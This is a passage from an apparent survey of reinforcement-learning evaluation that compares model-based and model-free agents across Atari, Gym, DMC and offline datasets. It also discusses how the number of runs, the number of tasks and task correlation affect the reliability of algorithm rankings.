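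Atari 100K limits interactions but not computation. This suits problems where collecting real experience is the main constraint, as with a physical robot. For someone with a fast simulator, an algorithm that saves two hours of play but takes three weeks to compute is not worth using.

### Model-based and model-free methods since SimPLe

Both kinds of method have improved greatly since 2019. EfficientZero, a model-based agent, reached a mean of 1.904 and a median of 1.160. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports that EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human reference on both measures after two hours of play. EfficientZero uses its model to look ahead before choosing an action. This fits a suggestion by van Hasselt and colleagues that models are more useful for choosing actions than for generating training data, because the agent then learns only from what really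 happens. But EfficientZero and SimPLe differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't test the suggestion.

Model-free methods caught up in 2023, when BBF matched EfficientZero's IQM using at most a quarter of the GPU time. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a mean of 2.247 and a median of 0.917 for BBF. BBF thus has a higher mean but a lower median than the model-based EfficientZero, a reversal of the earlier comparison in which the model-based SimPLe had a higher mean but a lower median than the retuned Rainbow.

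Part of BBF's training is to predict a compressed description of future states, which helps it learn what matters on the screen. It never uses a model to plan or to generate transitions for training. Schwarzer and colleagues found that its performance dropped substantially without the prediction task, and they note that EfficientZero has a very similar component. An agent can therefore get some of the benefit of learning to predict a game without using the predictions to act.

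More recent results don't settle which approach is better. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports superhuman scores for a new version of the model-based EfficientZero, while *Reinforcement Learning*, from the same year, still names BBF as the best algorithm on the test. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 1.25 for the model-based DreamerV3, ahead of two recent model-free methods at 0.91 and 0.93. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 1.10 for a model-based agent that plays all 26 games with one network, and 1.14 for STORM, an earlier model-based agent.

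In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five BBF agents into one, which raised the IQM from 0.84 to 0.96 but took about eight times as much computation. To save computation, they used a quarter as many updates per step as the best version of BBF, and they didn't run any model-based agents for comparison.

Mean scores now differ much more within each group than between the two groups' best methods. EfficientZero's mean is about five times SimPLe's, and BBF's is more than twice that of either model-free method that DreamerV3 beat, but the means of EfficientZero and BBF are within 20% of each other.

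## General-purpose methods compared across three suites

In 2019, researchers ran many model-based algorithms on 18 environments under common settings and found that no algorithm was consistently best. They also found that planning further ahead did not always improve results, and that ending episodes early, which often speeds up model-free learning, did not help model-based algorithms in the same way.

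Since then, researchers have built general-purpose algorithms, which keep the same hyperparameters on very different tasks. Most algorithms are more specialised. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that Rainbow, a standard choice for Atari, and TD3, a standard choice for continuous control, use different values for most of the hyperparameters they have in common. TD3's learning rate, for example, is 16 times Rainbow's. Because general-purpose algorithms can run on several suites without retuning, researchers can use them to better test whether an advantage for model-based methods holds widely.

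### How DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 use their models

The best evidence for a wide advantage comes from two model-based algorithms, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a Dyna-style method. Its model compresses each observation into a code, then predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. Starting from stored real experience, the policy acts inside the model for 16 steps at a time, and the actor and critic learn mainly from these imagined steps. In the real environment, the agent follows its policy without planning.

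DreamerV3 also has several techniques for coping with different scales of observations and rewards. It transforms numerical observations with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1,000 into 6.9 but leaves 0.1 almost unchanged. For rewards, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of levels, so small rewards don't produce a weaker training signal than large ones. MBPO had no such protection, and its model neglected DMC's small rewards.

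Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks in eight domains. It beat PPO in every domain and outscored MuZero on 57 Atari games. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds, it did better with 100 million frames than two specialised agents did with 1 billion. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. When Hafner and colleagues removed the stabilising techniques one at a time on 14 tasks, each proved critical on some tasks but could make no difference on others, so a test on a single task could easily have missed its benefit.

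TD-MPC2 plans with its compressed model, which, unlike DreamerV3's, never tries to reconstruct the original observation. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the planning procedure, which runs at every real step:

1. Generate 512 sequences of three actions, 24 of them from the learned policy and the rest at random.
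2. Predict the rewards along each sequence and add the estimated value of the state at the end.
3. Keep the 64 best sequences and draw new random ones close to them. Do this for six rounds.
4. Choose one of the best sequences, carry out only its first action, and plan again at the next step.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks from four domains. They also trained a single 317-million-parameter agent on 80 tasks with different bodies and action spaces. All the tasks were continuous control, so the range was narrower than DreamerV3's. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TD-MPC2 is one of the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, although reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks remain open problems.

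### MR.Q: learning to predict without planning

Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that model-based methods do well mainly because learning to predict gives them a useful description of the state, and that planning and imagined experience matter less. They built MR.Q to test this idea. It learns features, which are numbers describing each state and action, so that a linear layer can predict from them the reward, the next state's features and whether the episode ends. MR.Q trains these predictions over five steps at a time, then uses the features as inputs for an ordinary actor and critic. It counts as model-free because it never plans or trains its policy on predicted transitions.

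The idea has some support in theory. If values are a weighted sum of fixed features, model-based and model-free calculations give the same weights. In an invented case with one feature z, the reward equals z, the next feature is 0.75z and the discount factor is 0.8. A model-based method adds up the predicted rewards and gets z + 0.6z + 0.36z + … = 2.5z. A model-free method solves wz = z + 0.8 × w × 0.75z for the weight w and also gets 2.5z, since w = 2.5. Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that the error in the values is small if the features accurately predict rewards and later features. The practical algorithm departs from these assumptions by using a nonlinear critic, and its scores fell sharply in every suite when the researchers made the critic linear.

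### Scores on Gym, DMC and Atari

Fujimoto and colleagues ran MR.Q with one set of hyperparameters on five Gym tasks, 28 DMC tasks and 57 Atari games. They ran the DMC tasks twice, once with measurements such as joint angles as the input and once with images. Most results are averages over ten seeds. In the table, Gym scores are normalised so that TD3 scores 1, DMC scores are returns out of 1,000, and Atari scores use the usual human normalisation:

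| Algorithm | Type | Gym | DMC, measurements | DMC, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Model-based | 0.76 | 530 | 463 | 3.74 |
| TD-MPC2 | Model-based | 1.04 | 783 | 492 | – |
| MR.Q | Model-free | 1.46 | 835 | 602 | 2.54 |
| TD7 | Model-free | 1.57 | 566 | – | – |
| DrQ-v2 | Model-free | – | – | 510 | – |
| Rainbow | Model-free | – | – | – | 1.08 |
| PPO | Model-free | 0.45 | 254 | 110 | −0.09 |

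DreamerV3 is far ahead on Atari, though its network has 40 times as many parameters as MR.Q's. It does worse on Gym than TD3, an algorithm from 2018. TD7 leads on Gym but is well behind MR.Q and TD-MPC2 on DMC. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that there is a "striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks", even between suites as similar as Gym and DMC.

This fairly describes what happened to the specialised leaders, but the full rankings agree more than it suggests. Only two of the ten pairs of algorithms change places between Gym and DMC with measurements, and both pairs include TD7. Between the two versions of the Hopper alone, eight of the ten pairs changed places. MR.Q, TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and PPO also finish in the same order in all three continuous-control tests. Averaging over many tasks made the ranking much more stable here within continuous control, but that stability did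 not extend to Atari.

The experiment probably favours MR.Q somewhat. MR.Q's designers looked for choices that would work well across these benchmarks, while the other algorithms kept their recommended settings. TD7 ran on DMC with settings meant for Gym, and DreamerV3 ran on Gym with settings meant for DMC.

Tests of MR.Q's design show that relying on one suite can mislead a designer. Replacing its reward-prediction loss with squared error raised the average Gym score by 0.10 but lowered the Atari score by 0.79. Training the model to predict one step instead of five raised the Gym score by 0.07 but lowered the Atari score by 0.33. Someone who developed MR.Q on Gym alone might well have adopted both changes.

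### Eighteen DMC tasks or 28

The comparison between model-based and model-free methods also depends on which DMC tasks it includes. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 18 tasks with measurements as the input, so their test did not include at least ten of the 28 tasks in the later comparison. DreamerV3 did very badly on some of the 28, with an average return of 4 when a simulated dog had to run and 5 when a humanoid had to stand. MR.Q scored 569 and 868 on the same two tasks.

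Ten of the 28 tasks involve a dog, a humanoid, a quadruped or a fish. Averaging the published returns separately for these ten and for the other 18 gives:

| Algorithm | Type | The other 18 tasks | The ten tasks | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Model-based | 895 | 582 | 783 |
| MR.Q | Model-free | 869 | 776 | 835 |
| DreamerV3 | Model-based | 758 | 120 | 530 |
| TD7 | Model-free | 717 | 295 | 566 |

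On the 18 tasks, TD-MPC2 beats MR.Q and DreamerV3 beats TD7. On all 28, both results reverse. The gaps on the 18 tasks are fairly small, and the split was made after the results were known, so this is weak evidence that model-based methods are better on simpler bodies. But two researchers could use the same suite, algorithms and training runs and still disagree about whether the model-based methods won if they counted different tasks.

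### When planning makes an agent worse

Chang and colleagues, including Fujimoto, studied planning more directly. Because MR.Q and TD-MPC2 have similar models, they could add TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. They compared each algorithm with and without planning on 12 DMC tasks and five Gym tasks.

Planning lowered MR.Q's returns on 16 of the 17 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's returns on 11 of the 12 DMC tasks but lowered them on four of the five Gym tasks. The Hopper results again differed in direction between the two suites, as planning raised TD-MPC2's return by about 200 for hopping on DMC and lowered it by about 780 in Gym.

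The two algorithms' models were about equally accurate, although the usual explanation for such failures is an inaccurate model. In the task where a humanoid had to stand, MR.Q predicted the total return about ten times as accurately as TD-MPC2 did, yet planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

Planning can even fail with a perfect model. Chang and colleagues imagine a chain of states in which one action out of ten moves the agent forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The only reward is at the end of the chain. If a planner tries 1,000 random sequences of n actions, its chance of finding one that avoids the dead end is

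1 − (1 − 1/10ⁿ)^1000

This probability is 63% for three actions but one in ten million for ten. An agent that chose the action with the highest true value would succeed every time. TD-MPC2 is less vulnerable because it takes some of its sequences from a learned policy, but the example helps explain why it plans only three steps ahead.

Planning helped MR.Q on only one task, Gym's Ant. Chang and colleagues attribute its failure to help on the others to the critic's value estimates. The critic learns the value of following the policy, but the planner chooses the actions that the agent takes and stores. The critic therefore has to estimate the value of many of the policy's actions without data on their results. Some of these estimates will be too high, and a planner that compares hundreds of action sequences tends to pick the ones whose values are overestimated. Adding the planner did greatly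 increase overestimation, and Ant was the task with the least.

### Repairing the planner

Chang and colleagues' own algorithm, MRS.Q, adds planning to MR.Q and trains ten critics instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in training and in planning, which makes it cautious about actions it has rarely seen. They compared it with seven other methods on Gym, DMC and HumanoidBench, a suite of tasks for a simulated humanoid with or without hands. TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM are extensions of TD-MPC2, and SimbaV2 is model-free. DMC and HumanoidBench returns are divided by 1,000:

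| Algorithm | Plans? | Gym | DMC | Humanoid, no hands | Humanoid, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRS.Q | Yes | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| MR.Q | No | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | Yes | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SimbaV2 | No | 1.44 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | Yes | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | Yes | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
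| BOOM | Yes | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

MRS.Q comes first in three columns but fifth on DMC, while BMPC is first on DMC and seventh on Gym. Going back to two critics lowered MRS.Q's score by 0.63 on Gym but by only 0.04 on DMC, so a study confined to DMC would have shown little benefit from the repair. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less harm on DMC because its rewards are smoother and its episodes don't end early.

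Early termination may also explain TD-MPC2's results better than the difference between suites does. Of the five Gym tasks, planning helped TD-MPC2 only on half-cheetah, which is also the only one where episodes never end early.

However, TD-MPC2's Gym results depend heavily on which version of its code is used. It scored 0.41 in this study and 1.04 in the earlier one, with the same tasks and the same numbers of steps and seeds. Fujimoto and colleagues had used a separate version for tasks that can end early, while Chang and colleagues used a newer version meant for tasks with or without early endings. On Gym's humanoid, the average return was 6,071 with the older code and 297 with the newer. Planning can't be the main reason for the low score, because the older version also planned, and removing the planner from the newer one raised its return by only about 350. Chang and colleagues added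 episode endings to the three extensions in the same way as in the newer code, so the extensions' low Gym scores may have the same cause.

It is also unclear how much of MRS.Q's improvement over MR.Q comes from planning, because the published scores don't include a version of MR.Q with ten critics and no planner. On Gym, the two algorithms' confidence intervals overlap. MRS.Q also takes 53 hours to train on half-cheetah, compared with 10 for MR.Q, and most of the extra time goes into planning.

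### What holds in every suite

The most consistently supported claim is that learning to predict the environment helps an agent learn to act. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the prediction objective from MR.Q, its average score fell in all four tests, by 0.56 on Gym, 0.19 and 0.07 on the two versions of DMC (with returns divided by 1,000), and 0.78 on Atari. These figures come from one algorithm, but BBF also did much worse on Atari 100K without its prediction task, and Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 relies mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations.

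DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also show that a model-based method can do well on a wide range of tasks without retuning, which SimPLe's early results on 26 Atari games could not show. This finding covers only two algorithms, and DreamerV3's failures with the dog and the humanoid limit it even within continuous control. Model-based methods do not consistently learn faster than model-free ones across the suites. DreamerV3 beats every model-free method in the comparison on Atari but loses to both MR.Q and TD7 on Gym.

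Whether planning helps depends on the algorithm, the task and apparently the code. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the standard benchmarks may be too simple to show a reliable benefit, and that planning may matter more in settings as complex as Go. The HumanoidBench results partly support this. Adding a planner but not the extra critics to MR.Q lowered its average score on Gym, DMC and the humanoid without hands, but raised it from 0.31 to 0.38 on the humanoid with hands, which has many more joints to control.

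## How many runs and how many tasks a reliable ranking needs

Many comparisons are narrow because computing power is limited. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time. If a researcher can do only 60 runs of each algorithm, using them all on one task is a good way to test the local claim but a poor way to test the general claim. The researcher may still prefer it because it gives a precise answer, while a single run on each of 60 tasks seems to give only noise.

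### What a few runs can hide

The case for many runs on one task is strong but limited, because a few runs can give a badly wrong score. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve learning algorithms, one evolved algorithm either solves Mountain Car, with a return of about −130, or fails completely and gets −200. It averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten, with two failures in each case. If one run in five fails, three runs will include at least two failures about 10% of the time.

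Such uneven results are common. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 continuous-control tasks. The returns were compatible with a bell curve in only about 32% of cases. On one pendulum task, about 30% of PPO's runs failed.

Rare failures are easy to miss. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's runs on Puddle World, a small navigation task, go very badly. Ten runs have a 60% chance of including none of these failures, and DQN then looks better and more consistent than it is. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence intervals on two tasks were wider with 20 runs than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

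Detecting a small gap between algorithms takes many more runs than detecting a large one, because averaging n runs reduces the noise only by a factor of √n. For tests of AI agents, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of two percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting one point takes 36.

### Atari 100K with 100 runs per game

To measure how much the number of runs affects published rankings, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms on Atari 100K, with 100 runs for each of its 26 games. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported. Most papers had used three or five runs.

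The medians varied so much that some published rankings were probably wrong. Kielak's retuned Rainbow had a higher published median than the version by van Hasselt and colleagues, but the new runs suggest that van Hasselt's version may be better. Using few runs also biases the median, because noise changes which games have the middle scores. SPR's expected median with five runs differed from its expected median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of its average lead over DrQ. It took about 25 runs per game to reliably detect a 25% improvement in the median, and about 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

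Since few researchers can afford that, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM, which needs far fewer runs, and a confidence interval from a procedure called the stratified bootstrap:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the experiment had from its actual runs, allowing repeats.
2. Compute the IQM of all the drawn scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

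This worked well with about ten runs per game, but three runs gave intervals that were too narrow.

The procedure resamples the runs but not the games, so it estimates how much the result would change with new seeds on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the games, using results from the longer Atari test, the intervals became much wider.

Extra runs don't correct an unfair comparison either. The paper that introduced CURL, another of the five algorithms, reported the best of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored van Hasselt and colleagues' version of Rainbow the same way, it scored far higher than CURL's published results. Patterson and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated a comparison of SAC and DDPG on half-cheetah with 30 runs instead of five. SAC matched its published average only after they added an initial period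 of random actions, which was in the code but not in the paper. When neither algorithm used this period, a well-tuned DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs among tasks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether algorithm A is better than B on average over a target distribution. They draw m tasks from it at random and run both algorithms n times on each. A's true advantage differs between tasks with standard deviation σ_task. Within a task, the advantage measured from one run of each algorithm varies with standard deviation σ_seed. The variance of the estimated average advantage is then

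σ_task²/m + σ_seed²/(mn)

As an illustration with invented numbers, let both standard deviations be 10 points, let A's true average advantage be 5 points, and allow 60 runs of each algorithm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the results are:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error | Chance that B looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10.1 | 31% |
| 12 | 5 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.3% |

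The second term of the formula is the same in every row because the total number of runs is the same. With one task, nearly all the error comes from the choice of task, and even a million runs would reduce the standard error only from 10.1 to 10.0.

The single-task result is precise, but only for that task. A 95% confidence interval from the 60 runs would extend about 2.5 points either way. Using this interval for the general claim would underestimate the uncertainty almost eightfold.

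Researchers in other fields have reached the same conclusion about how to allocate a fixed number of runs. *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison* (2018) reports Birattari's result that the best way to estimate average performance over a class of problems is to use as many problems as possible, with one run on each. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) derives the same rule for programs that write code.

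The rule assumes that adding a new task takes no more effort than another run on an old one. If preparing a task takes as much effort as c runs, the variance for a fixed total effort is lowest with (σ_seed/σ_task) × √c runs per task. With equal standard deviations and c = 9, that is three runs per task. A single run per task also makes it impossible to tell whether a low score was due to the task or to bad luck.

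Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, use a similar formula to compare robots that handle randomly arranged IKEA shelves. In their model, the first term of the variance disappears if both robots face the same arrangements, because the shared difficulty cancels.

This assumes that no arrangement suits one robot better than the other. In the formula above, σ_task covers only the variation left after shared difficulty cancels, and the reversals between the two Hoppers show that this variation can be large.

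When computing power is limited, it is usually better to do fewer runs per task than to use fewer tasks. Patterson and colleagues suggest treating a collection of related environments as one large environment, with a few runs in each. This takes little more computation than doing the same total number of runs in a single environment.

### Why similar tasks add little

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the target distribution. But researchers usually take a ready-made suite, whose tasks may share features that favour the same algorithm. If the advantages on any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the first term becomes

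σ_task² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

With ρ = 0.5 and the same invented numbers, the standard error for 12 tasks rises from 3.2 to 7.5, and the chance that B looks better rises from 6% to 25%. Using sixty tasks would lower the standard error only to 7.2. In the first term, the 12 tasks count as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of tasks with this correlation counts as more than two, so a suite of similar tasks is not much better than a single task.

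*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) applies the same correction to an experiment with five AI models and nine seeds. Runs that shared a seed had a correlation of 0.69, so the 45 runs contained about as much information as 12 independent ones.

This problem is hard to detect using results from only one suite, because an advantage shared by all its tasks looks like a general advantage. In the example, the researcher would see only the differences between the 12 tasks and would calculate a standard error of about 2.4, a third of the true figure. MBPO's success on all six Gym tasks may be a real instance of the problem, since researchers could not have determined from the spread of the six results how much of that success was due to the scale of Gym's rewards.

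None of this applies if only one task matters. If a city wants to control one particular intersection, differences between intersections are irrelevant. Doing all 60 runs there gives a standard error of 1.3, while spreading them over 60 intersections leaves one run at that intersection, with a standard error of 10.

### How many runs it takes to rank eight algorithms

Jordan and colleagues (2024) investigated how many runs a reliable ranking needs when the set of tasks is fixed. They compared eight algorithms in 14 small environments, including Mountain Car, pole balancing and grid mazes. Their measure of an algorithm's overall performance is a weighted average:

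y(A) = Σ q(E, k) × g(A, E, k)

Here g is A's average performance in environment E divided by that of a reference algorithm k, both measured from the lowest possible score. All eight algorithms serve as references, because using only one could favour some algorithms over others. The weights q(E, k) add up to 1.

They tried equal weights and "adversarial" weights, which come from an imaginary two-player game. One player picks an algorithm to maximise the relative score, and the other picks an environment and a reference to minimise it. Both may randomise, and the weights are the probabilities in the second player's best mixture of choices.

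In the earlier invented three-task example, the game gives 69% of the weight to the hopping robot, with A as the reference, and 31% to the maze, with B as the reference. A and B then tie at 0.85, whereas B would lead under equal weights. Adding ten copies of the maze would increase that lead but would not affect the tie.

Jordan and colleagues ran each algorithm about 334,000 times in each environment, over 37 million runs in all, and treated the results as the truth to find out how often a smaller experiment would give the right answer. They simulated each experiment by drawing between 10 and 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, and repeated this 1,000 times for each size.

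With 100 runs, the 95% confidence intervals were on average 0.15 wide for equal weights and 0.18 for adversarial weights, on a scale where most scores are between 0 and 1. With fewer runs, the intervals for equal weights missed the true value too often. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs, unless one was clearly ahead everywhere. Jordan and colleagues recommend at least 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment, and say adversarial weights could require 1,000 or more. At the rate Agarwal and colleagues give, 100 runs on 50 Atari games would take 20,000 GPU days for each algorithm, or about 55 years on one GPU.

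Even a large number of runs may not be enough to rank algorithms that perform similarly. In their 2020 study, Jordan and colleagues ran 11 algorithms 10,000 times in each of 15 small environments. Two algorithms were clearly better than the other nine, but the researchers could not tell which of the two was better.

Many comparisons probably need fewer runs than this. Some of the algorithms in these studies were run with hyperparameters drawn at random each time, which adds variation that a tuned algorithm would not have. The 2024 study also uses the mean, which is sensitive to rare failures. Agarwal and colleagues need only about ten runs per game because they pool the games and use the IQM. But the IQM reduces the number of runs needed partly by ignoring the worst quarter of the scores. Patterson and colleagues object that on a single task this can hide the failures that a user of DQN should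 know about.

Even 1,000 runs cannot show whether a ranking would hold outside the 14 environments in the 2024 study, and adding more runs would not help. The study's intervals treat those environments as given, so they leave out the first term of the variance formula and show only how well an experiment ranks algorithms in those environments.

### Experiments that explain an algorithm's behaviour

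Jordan and colleagues (2024) conclude that benchmarks should not be the only evidence for a new idea. They recommend adding scientific testing, J. N. Hooker's 1995 term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. A ranking shows which algorithm did best but not why. Of the 144 papers in their survey, 51 (35%) included an experiment they counted as scientific testing.

Their own example is a small maze of four rooms with two goals. One goal is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and the other is 17 steps away and gives 10. An agent that explores too little will settle for the nearer one. The researchers added two exploration methods to Sarsa(λ), separately and together:

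- **Bonuses:** the agent gets an extra reward of β/√n for an action it has taken n times in the same state.
- **Restarts:** episodes begin in states that the agent has already visited, with rarely visited states more likely.

Jordan and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods improve the agent's behaviour throughout the maze or only along its usual routes. A score from the start state doesn't measure this, so they compared the learned policy's value with the best achievable value in every state, averaging over 100 runs. The methods with restarts improved the policy over a larger part of the maze and did about as well as starting in random places. None of the methods came close to the best values everywhere. Jordan and colleagues suspect this is partly because the learning rate did not fall over time.

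They also varied the size of the bonus. With β = 5, the first bonus for an action is as large as the reward at the nearer goal, and it falls to 0.5 after 100 repetitions. The agent practically ignored both goals until the bonuses shrank. With a very small β, it tended to get stuck at the nearer goal. A benchmark that used only one value of β might have shown bonuses winning or losing without revealing that the result depended on their size relative to the rewards.

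One simple task can be enough for such an experiment, and it need not be chosen at random, because the hypothesis is not about an average over many tasks. For example, a claim that an algorithm always converges is false if it fails to converge once. Patterson and colleagues describe a famous case with only seven states, Baird's counterexample from 1995. It shows that temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating values, can diverge when the agent learns about one policy from data collected by another.

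The researcher can also choose a task that makes the effect large, and so need fewer runs to detect it. In the repair of MBPO, for example, three seeds for each combination of changes were enough because the differences were so large.

An explanation of why a method works still has to be tested on other tasks. The four-room maze is small enough for the agent to count its visits to every state, but an agent that sees images needs a neural network to estimate which states are new, and those estimates may be poor. The explanation helps identify what to check. If restarts help because they let the agent practise in places it rarely reaches, they should help most in tasks where good rewards are far from the start. A claim about a whole class of tasks needs a premise of this kind, which a ranking alone does not supply.

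### Replies on behalf of benchmarks

A defender of benchmarks can reply that people have to choose an algorithm even when the evidence is weak. In the illustration above, the winner on a single random task was the better algorithm 69% of the time. If two algorithms cost the same to use, an engineer doesn't need 95% confidence to choose between them and can reasonably pick the winner, though a paper would need stronger evidence to state that one is better.

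Benchmarks may also come to need less computing time. *CRAX* reports 20 seeds in each of eight environments, with 500 million steps per run, on a fast simulator. *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) describes a method for testing optimisation algorithms that cut the number of runs by about half by stopping once the results had stabilised. However, Jordan and colleagues warned in 2020 that using the results to decide when to stop can bias them unless the analysis allows for it. Halving the number of runs would also not close the gap between five runs and several hundred.

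The best reply is that controlled experiments can also mislead researchers if the tasks are unrepresentative. Patterson and colleagues cite work by Taïga and colleagues on exploration in Atari. Researchers had concentrated on a few games where exploration is especially hard, and had developed methods that reward the agent for reaching rarely visited states, much like the bonuses in the four-room maze. Tests on the whole suite showed that a much simpler method, taking a random action now and then, did better overall, which the targeted tests had not shown. Jordan and colleagues (2024) accept this role for benchmarks, and would use them after the controlled experiments to check that an idea still works in larger and less controlled environments. They think these checks can be less rigorous because the claims they support are weaker.

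## Offline learning: how the choice of datasets changes the winner

Researchers can test whether a small benchmark is enough by ranking algorithms on many tasks, then checking how often a subset of those tasks would have produced a different winner. Omi, Bae and colleagues did this in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (September 2026) for offline policy learning, in which an algorithm learns from recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours.

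### Learning from recorded behaviour

An offline dataset contains the states, actions and rewards from episodes in which a person, a hand-written program or another learning agent chose the actions. The algorithm trains on this data, and the researchers then score the finished policy in the simulator. Offline learning is useful where trying out actions would be slow, expensive or unsafe.

Some of the algorithms imitate the recorded behaviour. Others use the rewards to look for better behaviour, but they may greatly overestimate the value of an action that the data doesn't contain, and the policy will then choose that action. An online agent would try the action, get a poor return and correct the estimate, but an offline agent never gets that feedback. Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the data.

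| Algorithm | How it learns |
|---|---|
| BC (behaviour cloning) | Copies the recorded actions |
| BCP | Copies only the episodes with the highest returns |
| ACT | Copies short sequences of actions instead of single actions |
| VQ-BeT | Copies actions through a set of learned codes, which can represent several ways of doing a task |
| Diffusion Policy | Refines random noise step by step into a sequence of actions |
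| DT (Decision Transformer) | Predicts the next action from the recent past and a desired return |
| BCQ | Chooses high-value actions from among those that resemble the data |
| CQL | Keeps its value estimates deliberately low |
| IQL | Learns values without evaluating actions outside the data |
| ReBRAC | Adds penalties to TD3 for departing from the data |

Omi and colleagues ran all ten algorithms on 57 continuous-control datasets and five of them (BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and DT) on 57 Atari games. They left five games out of the analysis because their data contained almost no reward.

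The scores were normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and the policy that produced the data gets 1. A score therefore depends partly on how well that policy performed. On one pendulum-balancing dataset, BCQ, CQL and IQL all scored 11.13, because the data came from an agent that had trained for only 10,000 steps.

They combined scores using the IQM and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. A score above 1 counts as no shortfall, so scores of 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 give a gap of (0.6 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.23. ACT came first on continuous control by both measures, and BCP came first on Atari.

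### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every pair of algorithms:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Suppose a full suite ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D, and a subset ranks them B, A, C, D. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the subset ranks them D, A, B, C, three pairs are reversed and τ is 0, the average for unrelated rankings. τ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite rankings.

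The traffic-signal rankings in Ingolstadt and Salt Lake City agreed on ten of 15 pairs of algorithms, which gives a τ of 0.33. For the five algorithms that Fujimoto and colleagues ran on both hopping tasks, τ is −0.6.

τ counts every pair equally, so it does not show whether the winner is right. In the example, the rankings B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C both have a τ of 0.67 with the full suite, but only the second has the correct winner.

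### Random subsets with a different winner

Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes. They counted how often an algorithm other than ACT came first by both the IQM and the optimality gap. They also estimated the rate for subsets of 25:

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
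| 20 | 15.45% |
| 25 | About 10% |

Published papers use benchmarks of similar size. The paper that introduced Decision Transformer used about a dozen continuous-control datasets, and a later paper on a widely used software library used 17. Doubling the number of datasets from 10 to 20 reduced the rate of different winners by only a little over a third.

The rates probably underestimate how often a researcher would name the wrong winner. A subset counts only if one rival beats ACT on both measures, but many papers report just one. Each subset is also part of the suite used to check it. A subset of 20 contains over a third of the 57 datasets, so some agreement is guaranteed. Agreement with 57 new datasets would presumably be lower.

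A researcher who chooses the datasets after seeing the results can skew the comparison much more than random selection would. Among the 8,000 random subsets, Omi and colleagues found one with 12 datasets where ACT was clearly first, one with ten where DT was, and one with 12 where BCQ was. Atari-5's designers searched for the games that best predicted results on the full suite, but a researcher could use the same kind of search to find datasets that misrepresent the full set. Omi and colleagues checked only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, since 57 datasets give about 700 billion subsets of 12.

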